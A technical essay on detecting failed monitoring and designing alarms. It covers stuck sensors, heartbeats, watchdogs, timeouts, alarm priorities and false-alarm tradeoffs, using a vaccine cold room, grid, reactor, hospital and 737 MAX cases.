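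Cars use checksums to confirm that the dashboard has drawn its warning symbols correctly. Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl (2024), in *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering*, point out that this check fails when designers blend, bend or resize the symbols, because the pixels no longer match even though a driver can still read the symbol. They propose a trained model that separates readable symbols from corrupted ones. The model tolerates a few wrong pixels, but it replaces an exact comparison with a classification that can be wrong. In a control room, it is easier to keep critical values and the frame counter in an area of the screen without visual effects.

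### Stuck sensors and failed commands

All of these checks can pass while the probe in the cold room is stuck. Comparing its readings with those from a second probe that has its own wiring can reveal the fault.

The software could raise an alarm when the two probes' readings differ by more than 0.5 °C. While the room stays at 5 °C, the stuck probe and the working one agree, so the software can't detect the fault. If the cooler then stops and the room warms by 2 °C an hour, the difference reaches 0.5 °C after 15 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes of the hour to move the vaccines. A tolerance of 1 °C would reduce false alarms from ordinary differences between the probes, but detection would take 30 minutes.

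Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three, the software can use the two readings that agree. This fails when the same cause affects two of the sensors. For example, if ice blocks two of an aircraft's three pitot tubes, which measure airspeed from air pressure, the two wrong readings can agree and the software can reject the correct one.

*Honeywell Enhancing Airplane State Awareness (EASA) Project* (Whitlow and Dillard, 2020) describes a statistical check that supplements this voting. The software models how each input normally behaves and sets a threshold for unusual behaviour, using measures such as how much the airspeed reading varies. If a measure is moving towards its threshold, the software extends the trend linearly to estimate when it will cross, and updates the estimate as new readings arrive. It also tries to identify which input is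 wrong. Pilots in a NASA simulator rated the prototype favourably, but their ratings don't measure how many faults it would miss in service.

The same idea could detect a stuck probe without a second probe. A working probe's readings usually rise and fall slightly as the cooler switches on and off, so a perfectly flat line for an hour is suspicious. The check has to use unrounded readings, because rounding to a tenth of a degree can make a working probe's readings look flat too.

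Readback detects a command that had no effect. When the controller sends "cooler on", the display should show the command as pending until the cooler reports its own state. If no report arrives within the normal starting time, the display should show that the command failed. Hill and colleagues ask for this kind of feedback at Fermilab, with each command shown as pending, successful, failed or incomplete. What readback confirms depends on the source of the report. A signal from the relay confirms that the switch closed, and a measurement of the motor's current also confirms that the motor is drawing power, but neither confirms that the room is getting colder.

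### Test alarms

A test alarm checks the whole alarm path by sending a false reading through it. The equipment creates a reading of 9 °C at the probe's input and marks it as a test. The reading passes through the controller, the network and the server to the alarm software, which compares it with the 8 °C limit. A separate device announces a fault if no alarm comes out at the other end within a set time.

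Testing the alarm is the only one of these methods that would directly catch an alarm that an installer had connected to a spare input, and the test has to start from the real input to do so. Pressing a "test buzzer" button at the desk confirms only that the buzzer works. Injecting an electrical signal after the probe leaves the probe untested, so a complete test would warm the probe slightly.

Test alarms have their own risks. The software must not ignore a real 9 °C reading because a test is running, and it should end the test automatically if the technician forgets to. If the programmers send marked test messages through separate code, the test can pass while the code for real alarms is broken. Alarm software that is tested every ten minutes can also be dead for nearly ten minutes before the next test starts.

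No single method covers all six equipment faults in the cold room.

| Fault | Age limit | Heartbeat along the data's route | Frame counter on the screen | Second probe, compared by the same software | Test alarm from the probe's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe sticks at 5.0 °C | No | No | No | Yes, once the room's temperature changes | Only if the test warms the probe |
| Controller halts and the radio repeats the last number | Yes, if the old measurement time comes with it | Yes | No | Yes, if the second probe does not use the controller | Yes |
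| Radio link drops | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the second probe has its own link | Yes |
| Server stops storing values | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alarm software stops comparing | No | Yes, if the alarm software passes the count on | No | No | Yes |
| Screen stops redrawing | No, because the displayed age freezes too | Only if the watchdog reads the count from the screen | Yes | No | Only if the test checks the screen as well as the buzzer |

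### Choosing a timeout

A watchdog must wait long enough to ignore an occasional lost message but still leave the operator time to act. An example shows how much each extra second of waiting can reduce false alarms.

Suppose a controller sends a heartbeat every 2 seconds, and the watchdog raises an alarm after three in a row fail to arrive. If the link dies just after a heartbeat, the third missed one is due 6 seconds later, so detection can take up to about 6 seconds, plus the time to redraw the screen.

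If the network loses 1 percent of messages, each independently, the chance of losing any particular three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. There are 43,200 beats in a day, so a healthy channel produces about 0.04 false alarms a day, or one about every three weeks. That rate may be acceptable for one channel, but a plant with 500 channels would have about 21 false alarms a day.

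Waiting for a fourth miss makes a false alarm 100 times less likely. The 500 channels then produce about one false alarm every five days, and detection takes up to about 8 seconds.

| | Three misses | Four misses |
|---|---|---|
| Longest detection time, before redrawing | About 6 s | About 8 s |
| Time left from one minute | About 54 s | About 52 s |
| False alarms a day on one channel, independent losses | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
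| False alarms a day on 500 channels, independent losses | 21 | 0.2 |
| False alarms a day on 500 channels, losses in bursts | 27,000 | 13,500 |

If only 60 seconds are available, waiting for a fourth miss uses 2 of them and removes 99 percent of the false alarms, so it is usually the better choice. The operator has to notice the alarm, decide what to do and do it in the time left. Either setting works if this takes 45 seconds, but neither leaves enough time if it takes 55, and the system then needs automatic protection, such as the shutdown at Hatch.

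The last row of the table covers losses that are not independent, because radio interference or a busy network often blocks several messages together. In this row, the network still loses 1 percent of messages overall, but after one loss the next message has a 50 percent chance of being lost too. Each channel then has about 54 runs of three or more losses a day, compared with one every few weeks when losses are independent. Requiring a fourth miss only halves the number.

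If a network switch takes ten seconds to restart, all 500 channels miss about five beats at once, and either setting raises 500 alarms for one event. A single heartbeat for the shared link would raise one alarm, and age limits on individual readings could catch smaller faults.

Designers should therefore measure how long real gaps last before choosing a timeout. If nearly all end within 10 seconds, those gaps would not trigger a 15-second timeout, which would still leave 45 seconds of the minute. If ordinary gaps last 50 seconds, no timeout will work well, and the network needs repair.

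### When alarms go quiet

In a plant with frequent routine alarms, a period without any is a sign of trouble. FirstEnergy's operators would normally have seen scores of alarms in the hour and a half after their alarm software stopped.

If routine alarms arrive at random at an average rate of 40 every 90 minutes, ten minutes should bring about 4.4 alarms. The probability of getting none in that time is e^−4.4, or about 1 percent, so ten minutes of silence would be suspicious.

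That 1 percent is the chance of ten silent minutes when the alarm software is working. The chance that the software is dead after such a silence also depends on how often it fails. If it is dead 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that it is dead rises to about 8 percent after ten silent minutes and about 88 percent after 20. At FirstEnergy, 20 minutes of silence would have ended at 14:34, half an hour before the first major line failed.

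A silence monitor that acts too early will still be wrong fairly often. At the assumed rate, a healthy system has a gap of ten minutes or more seven or eight times a day, but a gap of 20 minutes or more only about once every 11 days. A sensible response to a ten-minute gap is for the software to send a test alarm and notify the operator only if the test fails.

Real alarms cluster when equipment fails and thin out at night, so a monitor needs a separate expected rate for different hours and operating conditions. Inferring a fault from silence is also too slow to be useful in a quiet plant. If a cold room averages one alarm a day, the silence has to last more than four days before its probability falls to 1 percent. Regular test alarms solve this because a missing one can indicate a fault within minutes.

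### Keeping the watchdog separate

A watchdog is useful only if it keeps working when the thing it watches fails. It also has to get its message to someone.

If the watchdog and the alarm software share a power supply, one tripped breaker silences both. If they share a network, the watchdog may detect the failure but have no way to report it. At Hatch, according to Weiss and Iadonisi, the network trouble that disturbed the turbine also froze the operators' screens. If they share a screen, a freeze will also block the warning about it. In the cold room, the watchdog could be a small battery-backed box with its own buzzer at the front desk. It would receive the heartbeat from the end of the data's route and sound when the beats stopped, so a network failure would set it off.

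The watchdog can fail too. One safeguard is an alarm that sounds unless the watchdog continuously holds it off. For example, the watchdog might supply current to a relay that keeps a battery-powered buzzer silent, so that the buzzer sounds if the watchdog loses power. This does not catch a watchdog that keeps supplying the current after its program has stopped. A second watchdog in another place can check the first, but it can also fail, as can any others added, so a person still has to stop the heartbeat on purpose and see whether the alarm sounds.

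The more often someone tests the watchdog, the less likely operators are to miss a failure of the alarm software. Suppose a watchdog fails silently once in ten years on average. If a technician tests it every year, each failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the watchdog will be dead about 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, it will be dead about 0.4 percent of the time. If the alarm software fails once a year, for unrelated reasons, operators would miss a failure about once in 20 years with annual testing and once in 240 years with monthly testing.

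Those figures hold only if the alarm and the watchdog fail independently. If one alarm failure in ten comes from a power supply that the watchdog shares, the operators will miss a failure about once every ten years, even if the technician tests the watchdog every day. Giving the watchdog its own power supply would help more than adding a second watchdog to the shared supply.

### The rules for power grids and accelerators

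The American grid now has a rule against alarm systems failing silently, as FirstEnergy's did. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1(i)) applies to transmission operators, which run high-voltage lines, and balancing authorities, which keep supply matched to demand. Each must be able to show that it has "an alarm process monitor that provides notification(s) to its System Operators" when the alarm processor fails. A companion NERC standard sets the same requirement for reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas of the grid.

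NERC's board adopted the original version of the rule in May 2016, almost 13 years after the blackout. The rule is still in use. *Reliability Standards*, a table kept by NBEUB, the energy regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, lists TOP-010-1(i) with no successor, although the table includes other changes dated August 2026.

NERC is less clear about how separate the monitor has to be. It gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples and allows either a separate system or an application inside the monitoring system. An earlier draft required the monitor to be "independent", but NERC removed the word for clarity. The supporting explanation still states that the monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. A program on the same server could meet that condition if only the alarm software locked up, but not if the whole server failed, and FirstEnergy had both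 failures within an hour.

*Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* sets out how regulators grade violations. It is the British Columbia copy of the original standard from WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid. Having no monitor for the alarm processor is a "severe" violation, and having one that fails to notify operators when the processor stops is one level lower. Companies can use operator logs, printouts or system specifications as evidence of compliance. The standard sets no maximum detection time and does not require anyone to test the monitor by deliberately stopping the alarm software, so a company might satisfy an auditor with a specification for a monitor that has never had to detect a failure.

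In Fermilab's guidance, Hill and colleagues ask for a "system heartbeat", a sign on the display that data are still arriving from the control system, so that users can tell whether the data are live or out of date. An earlier edition, *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (Hill, Polzin and colleagues, 2023), contains the same requirement in the same words. It also has a separate requirement, based on feedback on a proposed overview screen, for displays to show when data are no longer current.

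The 2025 guide uses "should" for the heartbeat but "must" for the next item, testing alarms with real operators before deployment. It does not specify the heartbeat's interval, timeout or starting point. A designer could therefore comply by using a signal from the nearest server, which would continue even if the link from the accelerator to that server failed. Starting the heartbeat at the equipment that takes the measurements would make that failure detectable.

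## Deciding which faults to announce and how to show them

In one night, the checks on a single cold room could report a late heartbeat, two probes with different readings and a watchdog with a low battery. If all three set off the same buzzer, the pharmacist couldn't tell which ones mattered, so the designers need to work that out in advance.

### Ranking the faults

Industrial plants decide which faults to announce through rationalization, a review in which engineers and operators justify every alarm. The standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require it, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, recommends a similar approach. For each fault, the reviewers write down what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time is available. If the operator has nothing to do, the fault becomes a status indication or a job for maintenance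 staff. Otherwise, it becomes an alarm, with a priority based on how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator must act. Each plant defines its own priority levels, usually three or four.

| Fault in the cold room | Consequence if nobody responds | Pharmacist's response | Latest start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler stops | The room reaches 8 °C in 90 minutes | Move the vaccines (30 minutes) | 60 minutes after the cooler stops | High-priority alarm |
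| Radio link drops | Nobody would notice a cooler failure | Read the thermometer in the room (5 minutes) | 55 minutes, in case the cooler stopped at the same moment | High-priority alarm |
| Desk screen freezes, but a separate buzzer still works | The pharmacist reads an old temperature | Restart the screen | No fixed limit while the buzzer works | Low-priority alarm |
| Server stops saving the temperature history | A gap in the records | None | None | Status indication and a repair job |
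| Watchdog battery runs low | The watchdog may fail in a power cut | None that night | Several days | Repair job |

The first row shows that a buzzer set to 8 °C would sound too late, because the move has to begin half an hour before the room gets that warm. A buzzer set to 6 °C would sound after 30 minutes and leave another 30 before the deadline.

The same procedure can sort the 22 valve-controller faults that the NRC traced through a reactor's feedwater system. The five that force the crew to control the valve by hand should trigger alarms. The NRC recommends an alarm that shows the crew whether the valve is under automatic or manual control. The other 17 leave the automatic control working, so most could be reported to maintenance staff, with a repair deadline because a second fault might be much more serious.

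The exception is the false zero water level, which could lead an operator to pump in too much water. The reviewers should therefore consider what an operator might do after reading a false value, as well as what the fault does to the equipment.

### Priorities in hospitals and aircraft

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, sets an alarm's priority by the possible harm and how quickly it could develop. "Immediate" harm usually develops too fast for anyone to correct the problem by hand, while "prompt" harm usually leaves enough time.

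| Possible harm without a response | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

The standard distinguishes "physiological" alarms, which concern the patient, from "technical" alarms, which concern the equipment. A technical alarm can still be high priority, because a disconnected ventilator may be as urgent as any physiological problem.

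The American rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act. A warning is red and requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution is amber or yellow and requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory can be any colour except red or green. It requires awareness and may require a later response.

The two schemes can rank the same fault differently. Suppose the loss of a reading could hide a fatal problem that takes ten minutes to develop. The medical table makes this a high-priority alarm because the harm is death and its onset is prompt. Under the aircraft rule it might be only a caution, if the crew can safely finish what they are doing before they respond. The aircraft rule has an advantage for lost monitoring because it separates how soon people must know about a fault from how soon they must act on it. The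 pharmacist should know immediately that the temperature reading is no longer live, even if they can wait ten minutes before walking to the cold room.

### How urgent is a loss of monitoring?

None of these schemes gives lost monitoring a priority level of its own. A simple rule is to give it the same priority as the worst fault it could hide, or one level lower if an independent alarm for that fault still works. The operator can't tell whether the hidden fault has already started, so the deadline for checking is almost the same as the deadline for dealing with it. Checking is also usually quick. The pharmacist can read a thermometer in five minutes, while a spoiled stock of vaccines is expensive to replace.

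The obvious objection is that the hidden fault probably hasn't happened. Suppose the cooler fails on one night in 100 and the radio link drops on one night in 50, for unrelated reasons. When the link drops, the chance that the cooler has failed that night is only 1 percent, so treating the lost link as a cooler failure seems excessive.

But the chance is much higher when the two share a cause. If half of the cooler failures come from a tripped breaker that also cuts power to the radio, and the link drops for other reasons on one night in 50, the cooler has failed on about one in five of the nights when the link is down. A designer who doesn't know whether the two share a cause should assume they might. The objection does justify having the operator deal with a confirmed fault before a loss of monitoring when both have the same priority.

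The rule gives sensible priorities for the earlier failures. FirstEnergy's failed alarm software could hide the start of a blackout, so its loss would have had top priority. The company's working displays would not have lowered that priority, because they helped only if someone looked at the right line. The weekly notices given to drivers on the Cambrian line would not have lowered the priority of the failure there, for the same reason. At Hatch, automatic protection shut down the reactor without needing the turbine screens. That is a better safeguard than an independent alarm, so the frozen screens could have had a lower priority.

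In a large plant, the rule could produce too many high-priority alarms. If hundreds of sensors each guard against something serious, every brief dropout would require an urgent response. A second sensor with its own alarm lowers the priority of many of these, and a single alarm for a shared network failure can replace hundreds of others. The remaining alarms must not exceed the number an operator can handle.

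### A hospital central station

A central station is a screen at the nurses' desk that shows readings from the bedside monitors. The table applies the rule to a station covering 12 beds, using the medical priorities.

| Fault | Worst problem it could hide | Independent alarm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 beds lose their connection to the station | A cardiac arrest | The bedside monitors, if staff can hear them | High, or medium if someone can hear every monitor |
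| Bed 7's oxygen reading is stale because of a network fault | A dangerous fall in oxygen | The bedside monitor, if staff can hear it | High, or medium if someone can hear the monitor |
| Bed 7's oxygen reading is stale because the finger sensor slipped off | A dangerous fall in oxygen | None for oxygen, since the bedside monitor uses the same sensor | High |
| The archive stops recording, but live readings and alarms work | Evidence of an earlier heart rhythm problem | The live alarms | Low, with a repair job for the IT department |

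When all the beds disconnect, the station should raise one alarm instead of 12. Nurses respond by going to the beds, or at least standing where they can hear the bedside monitors. Staffing and closed doors affect whether they can already hear the monitors, and both change during the day, so the alarm should stay at high priority unless the hospital has checked that they can.

The two faults at bed 7 look identical at the desk, but a bedside alarm can cover only one of them. The station therefore needs to detect where the reading stopped. If it can't, it should treat the fault as one in which the bedside monitor has lost the reading too.

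The slipped sensor also shows a weakness in the rule. Finger sensors often come off when patients move, and if this set off a high-priority alarm each time, staff would soon stop treating the alarm as urgent. A nurse might reasonably choose a lower priority for a patient who is awake and about to go home, and keep the high priority for one who is heavily sedated. The rule ignores how likely the hidden problem is, but the nurse can take this into account because the patient's condition is good evidence of it.

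A failed archive is less urgent because the live alarms would still detect a new emergency. The alert should reach the clinical staff as well as the IT department, since a doctor may be planning to base treatment decisions on the recordings. The heart unit that Jabin described lost its live readings along with its recordings, so its fault belongs in the first row of the table.

### The 737 MAX alert that needed an optional display

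An aircraft's wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with a sensor on each side of its nose, and an "AOA Disagree" alert is supposed to appear when the two readings differ. Boeing intended the alert to be standard, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019), it worked only on jets with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which cost extra. On the other jets, pilots would see no alert even if the sensors disagreed.

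In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said the display software delivered to it had linked the alert to the optional indicator. Its engineers found the problem in 2017, within several months of the first MAX deliveries, and the company concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing did not tell airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, until after a Lion Air MAX crashed on 29 October 2018. According to Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, a Boeing safety review board also concluded that December that the missing alert was not a safety issue.

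Boeing argues in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that pilots' recommended actions, checklists and training rely on other instruments, not on this alert. If that is right, the ranking procedure would classify the disagreement as a status indication, because pilots would not need to act on it.

But the aircraft's flight-control software could also act on the sensor readings, and the Los Angeles Times reports that erroneous sensor data activated this software in both the Lion Air crash and a second crash in March 2019. When reviewers rank a sensor fault, they therefore need to ask what automatic equipment will do with the false reading and whether the operator can stop it. They would then rank a disagreement between the two sensors as high as the worst action the software could take.

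A working alert might not have saved either aircraft, because the pilots would have had to connect it with what the aircraft was doing and would have needed a procedure for responding. It was still worth fixing. Boeing had specified the alert as standard, and pilots who didn't know it was missing could reasonably have assumed that the sensors agreed when no alert appeared. Boeing fixed the problem by making the alert work independently of the indicator on every MAX. Telling airlines about the fault in 2017 would have been an easy interim measure.

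### How reactor crews respond to false readings

Once designers decide to announce a fault, they need to know how operators behave when their instruments are wrong. Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed the evidence for the NRC in its study of degraded digital controls, which also contains the valve-controller analysis.

In the most realistic experiment in the review, at Halden, two crews each worked through five accident scenarios, one with sound instruments and four with missing or incorrect readings. When a crew missed an instrument fault, its members were usually concentrating on their procedures or on parts of the accident that didn't involve the faulty reading. Crews typically noticed a fault when someone pointed out a suspicious reading to everyone else and the crew then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes an operator opened a valve and saw that a reading didn't change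 as it should have.

The instrument faults also led crews to choose the wrong procedures. The operators said they trusted displays with incorrect information less than displays with missing information. Because only two crews took part, these results can suggest how people make mistakes but can't show how often they make them.

The NRC also describes an experiment by Moray and colleagues with a graphical display that combined 35 sensor readings into one curve. The display generally helped people detect and diagnose plant faults. But when a single sensor failed, the curve became distorted and very hard to interpret, even though the plant was working normally. On ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings would have remained usable. The researchers did not measure how much the failed sensor affected people's performance.

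Plant records show that operators often lacked information that would have helped them. The crew that worked for over an hour with a dead alarm panel had no procedure for losing its alarms, and nobody had trained them to check the panel routinely. At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama, heavy network traffic disabled the controls for the pumps that circulate water through the reactor, and nothing warned the operators that the network was overloaded. The NRC thinks a warning would have led them to control the pumps manually. This may be optimistic, because the overload also kept them from controlling the pumps' speed.

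### What the study added to the reactor guidelines

The NRC used the study to write a new section of NUREG-0700, the guidelines its staff use to review control-room interfaces. O’Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010), in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, published an early version with three groups of display guidelines. Revision 3 of NUREG-0700, issued in 2020, has four:

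- **Monitoring the equipment (14.1).** Operators should be able to see how well the control system and its displays are working, and to request a check without disturbing the plant.
- **Responding to changes (14.2).** The interface should announce important faults, make false information look visibly different and help operators find the cause.
- **Source and validity (14.3).** Operators should be able to tell a measured value from a calculated one, and to see whether the system has confirmed that a value is valid.
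- **Backups (14.4).** Backup systems should be available, and the interface should help operators move to them.

The guidelines grade alerts by what the operator needs to do. An alarm is appropriate when a system can no longer do its job and this affects an important human task. Some alerts about lesser problems, such as slow screen updates or the loss of a spare component, should go to maintenance staff. This approach is close to the procedure in the industrial alarm standards. The guidelines don't set a priority for lost monitoring, so a plant still needs something like the worst-hidden-fault rule.

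The guidelines suggest putting the date and time on a display to show that it is working, but this is a weak example because a clock can keep running beside old readings. The guidelines are also not legally binding, so a reactor's designer may propose something else.

The section is still current. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, keeps it, and the main changes it lists are to other sections.

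### Showing a stale value

A display can blank a stale value, turn it grey, print its age or keep it with a warning. The choice depends on what the operator might do with the old number.

Blanking prevents anyone from acting on an old number, and the Halden crews' greater distrust of incorrect readings gives it some support. But it also removes the last known state, which an engineer may need when restoring a substation. An empty space may not look like a fault either, so the words "no reading" are clearer. In the feedwater system that the NRC studied, the screens go blank as a screensaver after about ten minutes without input, so operators there would learn that a blank screen is normal.

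Grey text keeps the number on screen but makes it less noticeable just when the operator should be looking at it. The NRC recommends in the general display guidelines of NUREG-0700 that the most important information stand out most. Many control rooms already show healthy equipment in grey to make alarm colours easy to see, so grey alone is a poor sign of a fault.

Printing each reading's age is more informative. The NRC recommends time information wherever an operator has to judge whether a value is current. But "40 minutes old" is useful only to someone who knows how fast the quantity can change, and a screen showing 200 ages would be hard to read. The display could show the age only when a reading is older than its limit.

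For a slowly changing quantity, it is usually best to keep the last value on display and add its age and a prominent warning. In the cold room, the last reading was 5.0 °C at 02:00, and the room warms by 2 °C an hour if the cooler stops. At 02:30 it should be no warmer than 6 °C, and the display could show "5.0 °C at 02:00, could now be 6.0 °C". By 03:30 it could have reached 8 °C, and the old reading no longer shows that the vaccines are safe. The designer would also have to allow for an open door, which could warm the room faster, and for a cooler that won't switch off, which could freeze the vaccines.

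A patient's heart rate can change completely within seconds, so an old value is almost useless for judging the current rate. The station should remove it from where staff look for the live rate and keep it in the history with the time it was recorded. An old value is also dangerous when an operator is adjusting the equipment being measured. The chemical plant operators who drove valves to their limits were waiting for a change in a reading that had stopped updating.

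The warning on an old value must also appear on anything calculated from it, such as a tank's inflow worked out from its level. A combined graphic like Moray's may need to be replaced by the individual gauges, because one bad reading can distort the whole shape.

Operators sometimes freeze a value themselves because it changes too fast to read. The NRC recommends showing the frozen copy beside the live display, with an obvious reminder that it is frozen, such as a flashing message. Otherwise, a colleague who sits down later could mistake the copy for a live reading.

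### What the alarm should say

A message about lost monitoring should tell the operator what has stopped, when it stopped, what still works and what to do. For the cold room, it might read: "No temperature readings from the cold room since 02:00. Last reading 5.0 °C. The second refrigerator is working normally. Read the thermometer in the cold room by 02:55."

The deadline is 55 minutes after the last reading, using the figure from the ranking table. Mentioning the second refrigerator lets the pharmacist know where the vaccines can go. By contrast, the "unknown exception" message on the Cambrian line did not identify what had failed or suggest a response, and it appeared inside a cabinet.

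For text, the NRC recommends short, active sentences that say what to do instead of what to avoid, with steps in the order they happen. It also warns against making messages so concise that they become cryptic. When automatic control fails, the interface should show operators that they now have manual control and either display the procedure or show where to find it.

The line about what still works needs to be based on recent evidence. In 2007, a power supply at the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio had deteriorated and could no longer carry its full load, but its status light still indicated normal operation. When a second power supply failed, the pumps that fed water to the reactor tripped, and the reactor shut down. If the system has no recent evidence that the second refrigerator is working, the message should leave that line out or say that the refrigerator's condition is unknown.

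### Sound, acknowledgement and escalation

Someone looking away from a screen won't see a message on it. The American aircraft rule requires warnings and cautions to get attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The same requirement makes sense for any loss of monitoring that operators must respond to by a deadline. The alert should use the normal sound for its priority, because operators could learn to treat a special "network fault" sound as the IT department's problem.

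Acknowledging the alarm should stop the sound but leave the warning on the stale value until a new measurement arrives. After the connection returns, the display should keep a record of the gap. If the heart unit's system had shown a warning at 11:00 and erased it when the connection came back, a nurse who was away from the desk would still not have discovered the missing recordings until 16:00.

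The system should also alert a second person if the first doesn't respond. Suppose someone must read the cold room's thermometer by 02:55, and the second pharmacist lives 20 minutes away. The system must then phone the second pharmacist by 02:35. Pressing the acknowledge button should not cancel that call, because the first pharmacist might press it and then have to deal with a customer. Entering the thermometer reading would be better evidence that someone has done the check.

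Hill and colleagues describe how control-room operators at Fermilab respond to alarms first and consult equipment experts about repairs they can't make themselves. When monitoring fails, an interface could send the operator a plain message about what to check and the expert a technical one about what to fix. At FirstEnergy, support staff knew about the server failures, but the operators who depended on those servers did not.

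### When the screen itself has failed

A frozen screen can't display a warning about itself. The battery-backed watchdog at the pharmacy's front desk can sound its buzzer, but staff can't tell from the buzzer alone what has failed. A printed label on the box can say, "If this sounds, the temperature display has stopped. Read the thermometer in the cold room." A phone alert over a separate network could send the same message to someone further away.

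When the main displays fail, operators need a backup. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body whose advice the NRC summarizes, suggests first deciding what the crew will do without the normal displays. They might shut the plant down immediately, hold it steady for a set period while monitoring its safety functions, continue to change its power, or handle a full emergency. Holding the plant steady requires only a few reliable instruments, but handling an emergency requires many more, along with working controls. In every case, the backup must not be vulnerable to the failure that disabled the main displays.

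The backup may also need more people. In one simulator study, crews followed emergency procedures on a computer system, usually with one or two people carrying them out. When the system failed, the crews went back to paper, and the work took three people. They managed the change, but they were new to the computer system and still familiar with paper. A crew that had used the computer for years might find the change much harder. There has to be enough time to find the extra people as well as to do the work.

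## Keeping false alarms low enough that operators respond

Even a well-worded alarm is useless if false alarms have led operators to ignore it. Designers can't simply eliminate false alarms, because most changes that reduce them also make a system miss more faults.

### How one threshold produces two kinds of error

Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff. A detector measures some quantity that tends to be higher when there is a fault. The quantity also varies at random, so some readings could come from either a healthy system or a faulty one. The designer chooses a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever a reading exceeds it.

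Suppose the cold room's software compares its two probes once an hour to check whether the first has started to read too high. When both probes work, the difference between their readings averages zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of random spread) of 0.2 °C. When the first probe has drifted, the difference averages 0.8 °C, with the same spread. If the differences follow a bell curve, each alarm threshold gives a different combination of false alarm rate and missed drift rate.

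| Threshold | Healthy checks that cause a false alarm | Checks that miss a drifted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 °C | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 °C | 0.1% | 16% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. Reducing both requires better evidence. The theory's measure of evidence quality is sensitivity, written d′, which here is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread, or 4. If the software averages four readings whose random errors are independent, the spread halves and d′ doubles to 8. At a threshold of 0.4 °C, both error rates then fall to about 0.003 percent. If the readings arrive a minute apart, waiting for all four delays the decision by three minutes.

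### Choosing the threshold by cost

Once the evidence is as good as the designer can make it, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of a fault, given everything the system has measured. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if there is no fault. Staying silent has an average cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

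p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm costs $5 of the pharmacist's time and a missed fault costs $5,000 in spoiled vaccines, the alarm should sound when the probability of a fault exceeds 5/5,005, or about 0.1 percent. Suppose a probe has drifted in 1 of every 1,000 hourly checks. A difference of 0.4 °C is equally likely whether or not the probe has drifted, so it leaves the probability of a fault at 1 in 1,000. The alarm threshold should therefore be almost exactly 0.4 °C. At that setting, only about 4 percent of alarms are real.

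A pharmacist who walked to the cold room 24 times for every real fault would probably stop going. The rule allows this mainly because it assumes that the operator always responds and that a false alarm has no effect on the response to the next alarm. It also assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate, that both costs are known and that a correct decision adds no cost, and it ignores the option of waiting for another reading.

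### Why rare faults make most alarms false

Faults are rare in well-maintained equipment, so even a small false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of fault-free checks. If a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, a detector that catches 99 percent of faults will catch 99 of the 100 faults in 100,000 checks. Any alarm in the other 99,900 checks is false.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
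|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Catching the last fault as well would raise the share in the first row only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms raises the positive predictive value much more. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

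The same detector can therefore seem trustworthy in one place and useless in another. In the experiments reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used a simulated alarm that caught 80 percent of faults and sounded in 40 percent of healthy cases throughout. They raised the share of alarms that were real from 10 to 90 percent just by making faults more common, from about 5 percent of cases to about 82 percent. A buyer can't predict how often an alarm will be right from the supplier's detection and false-alarm rates without also knowing how often the fault occurs.

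### What false alarms do to the next response

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that needed coordination and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

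Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for an operator who can't check them. If 75 percent of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as harmful as responding to a false one, responding to every alarm is correct 75 percent of the time, compared with only 62.5 percent for responding to a random three-quarters of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

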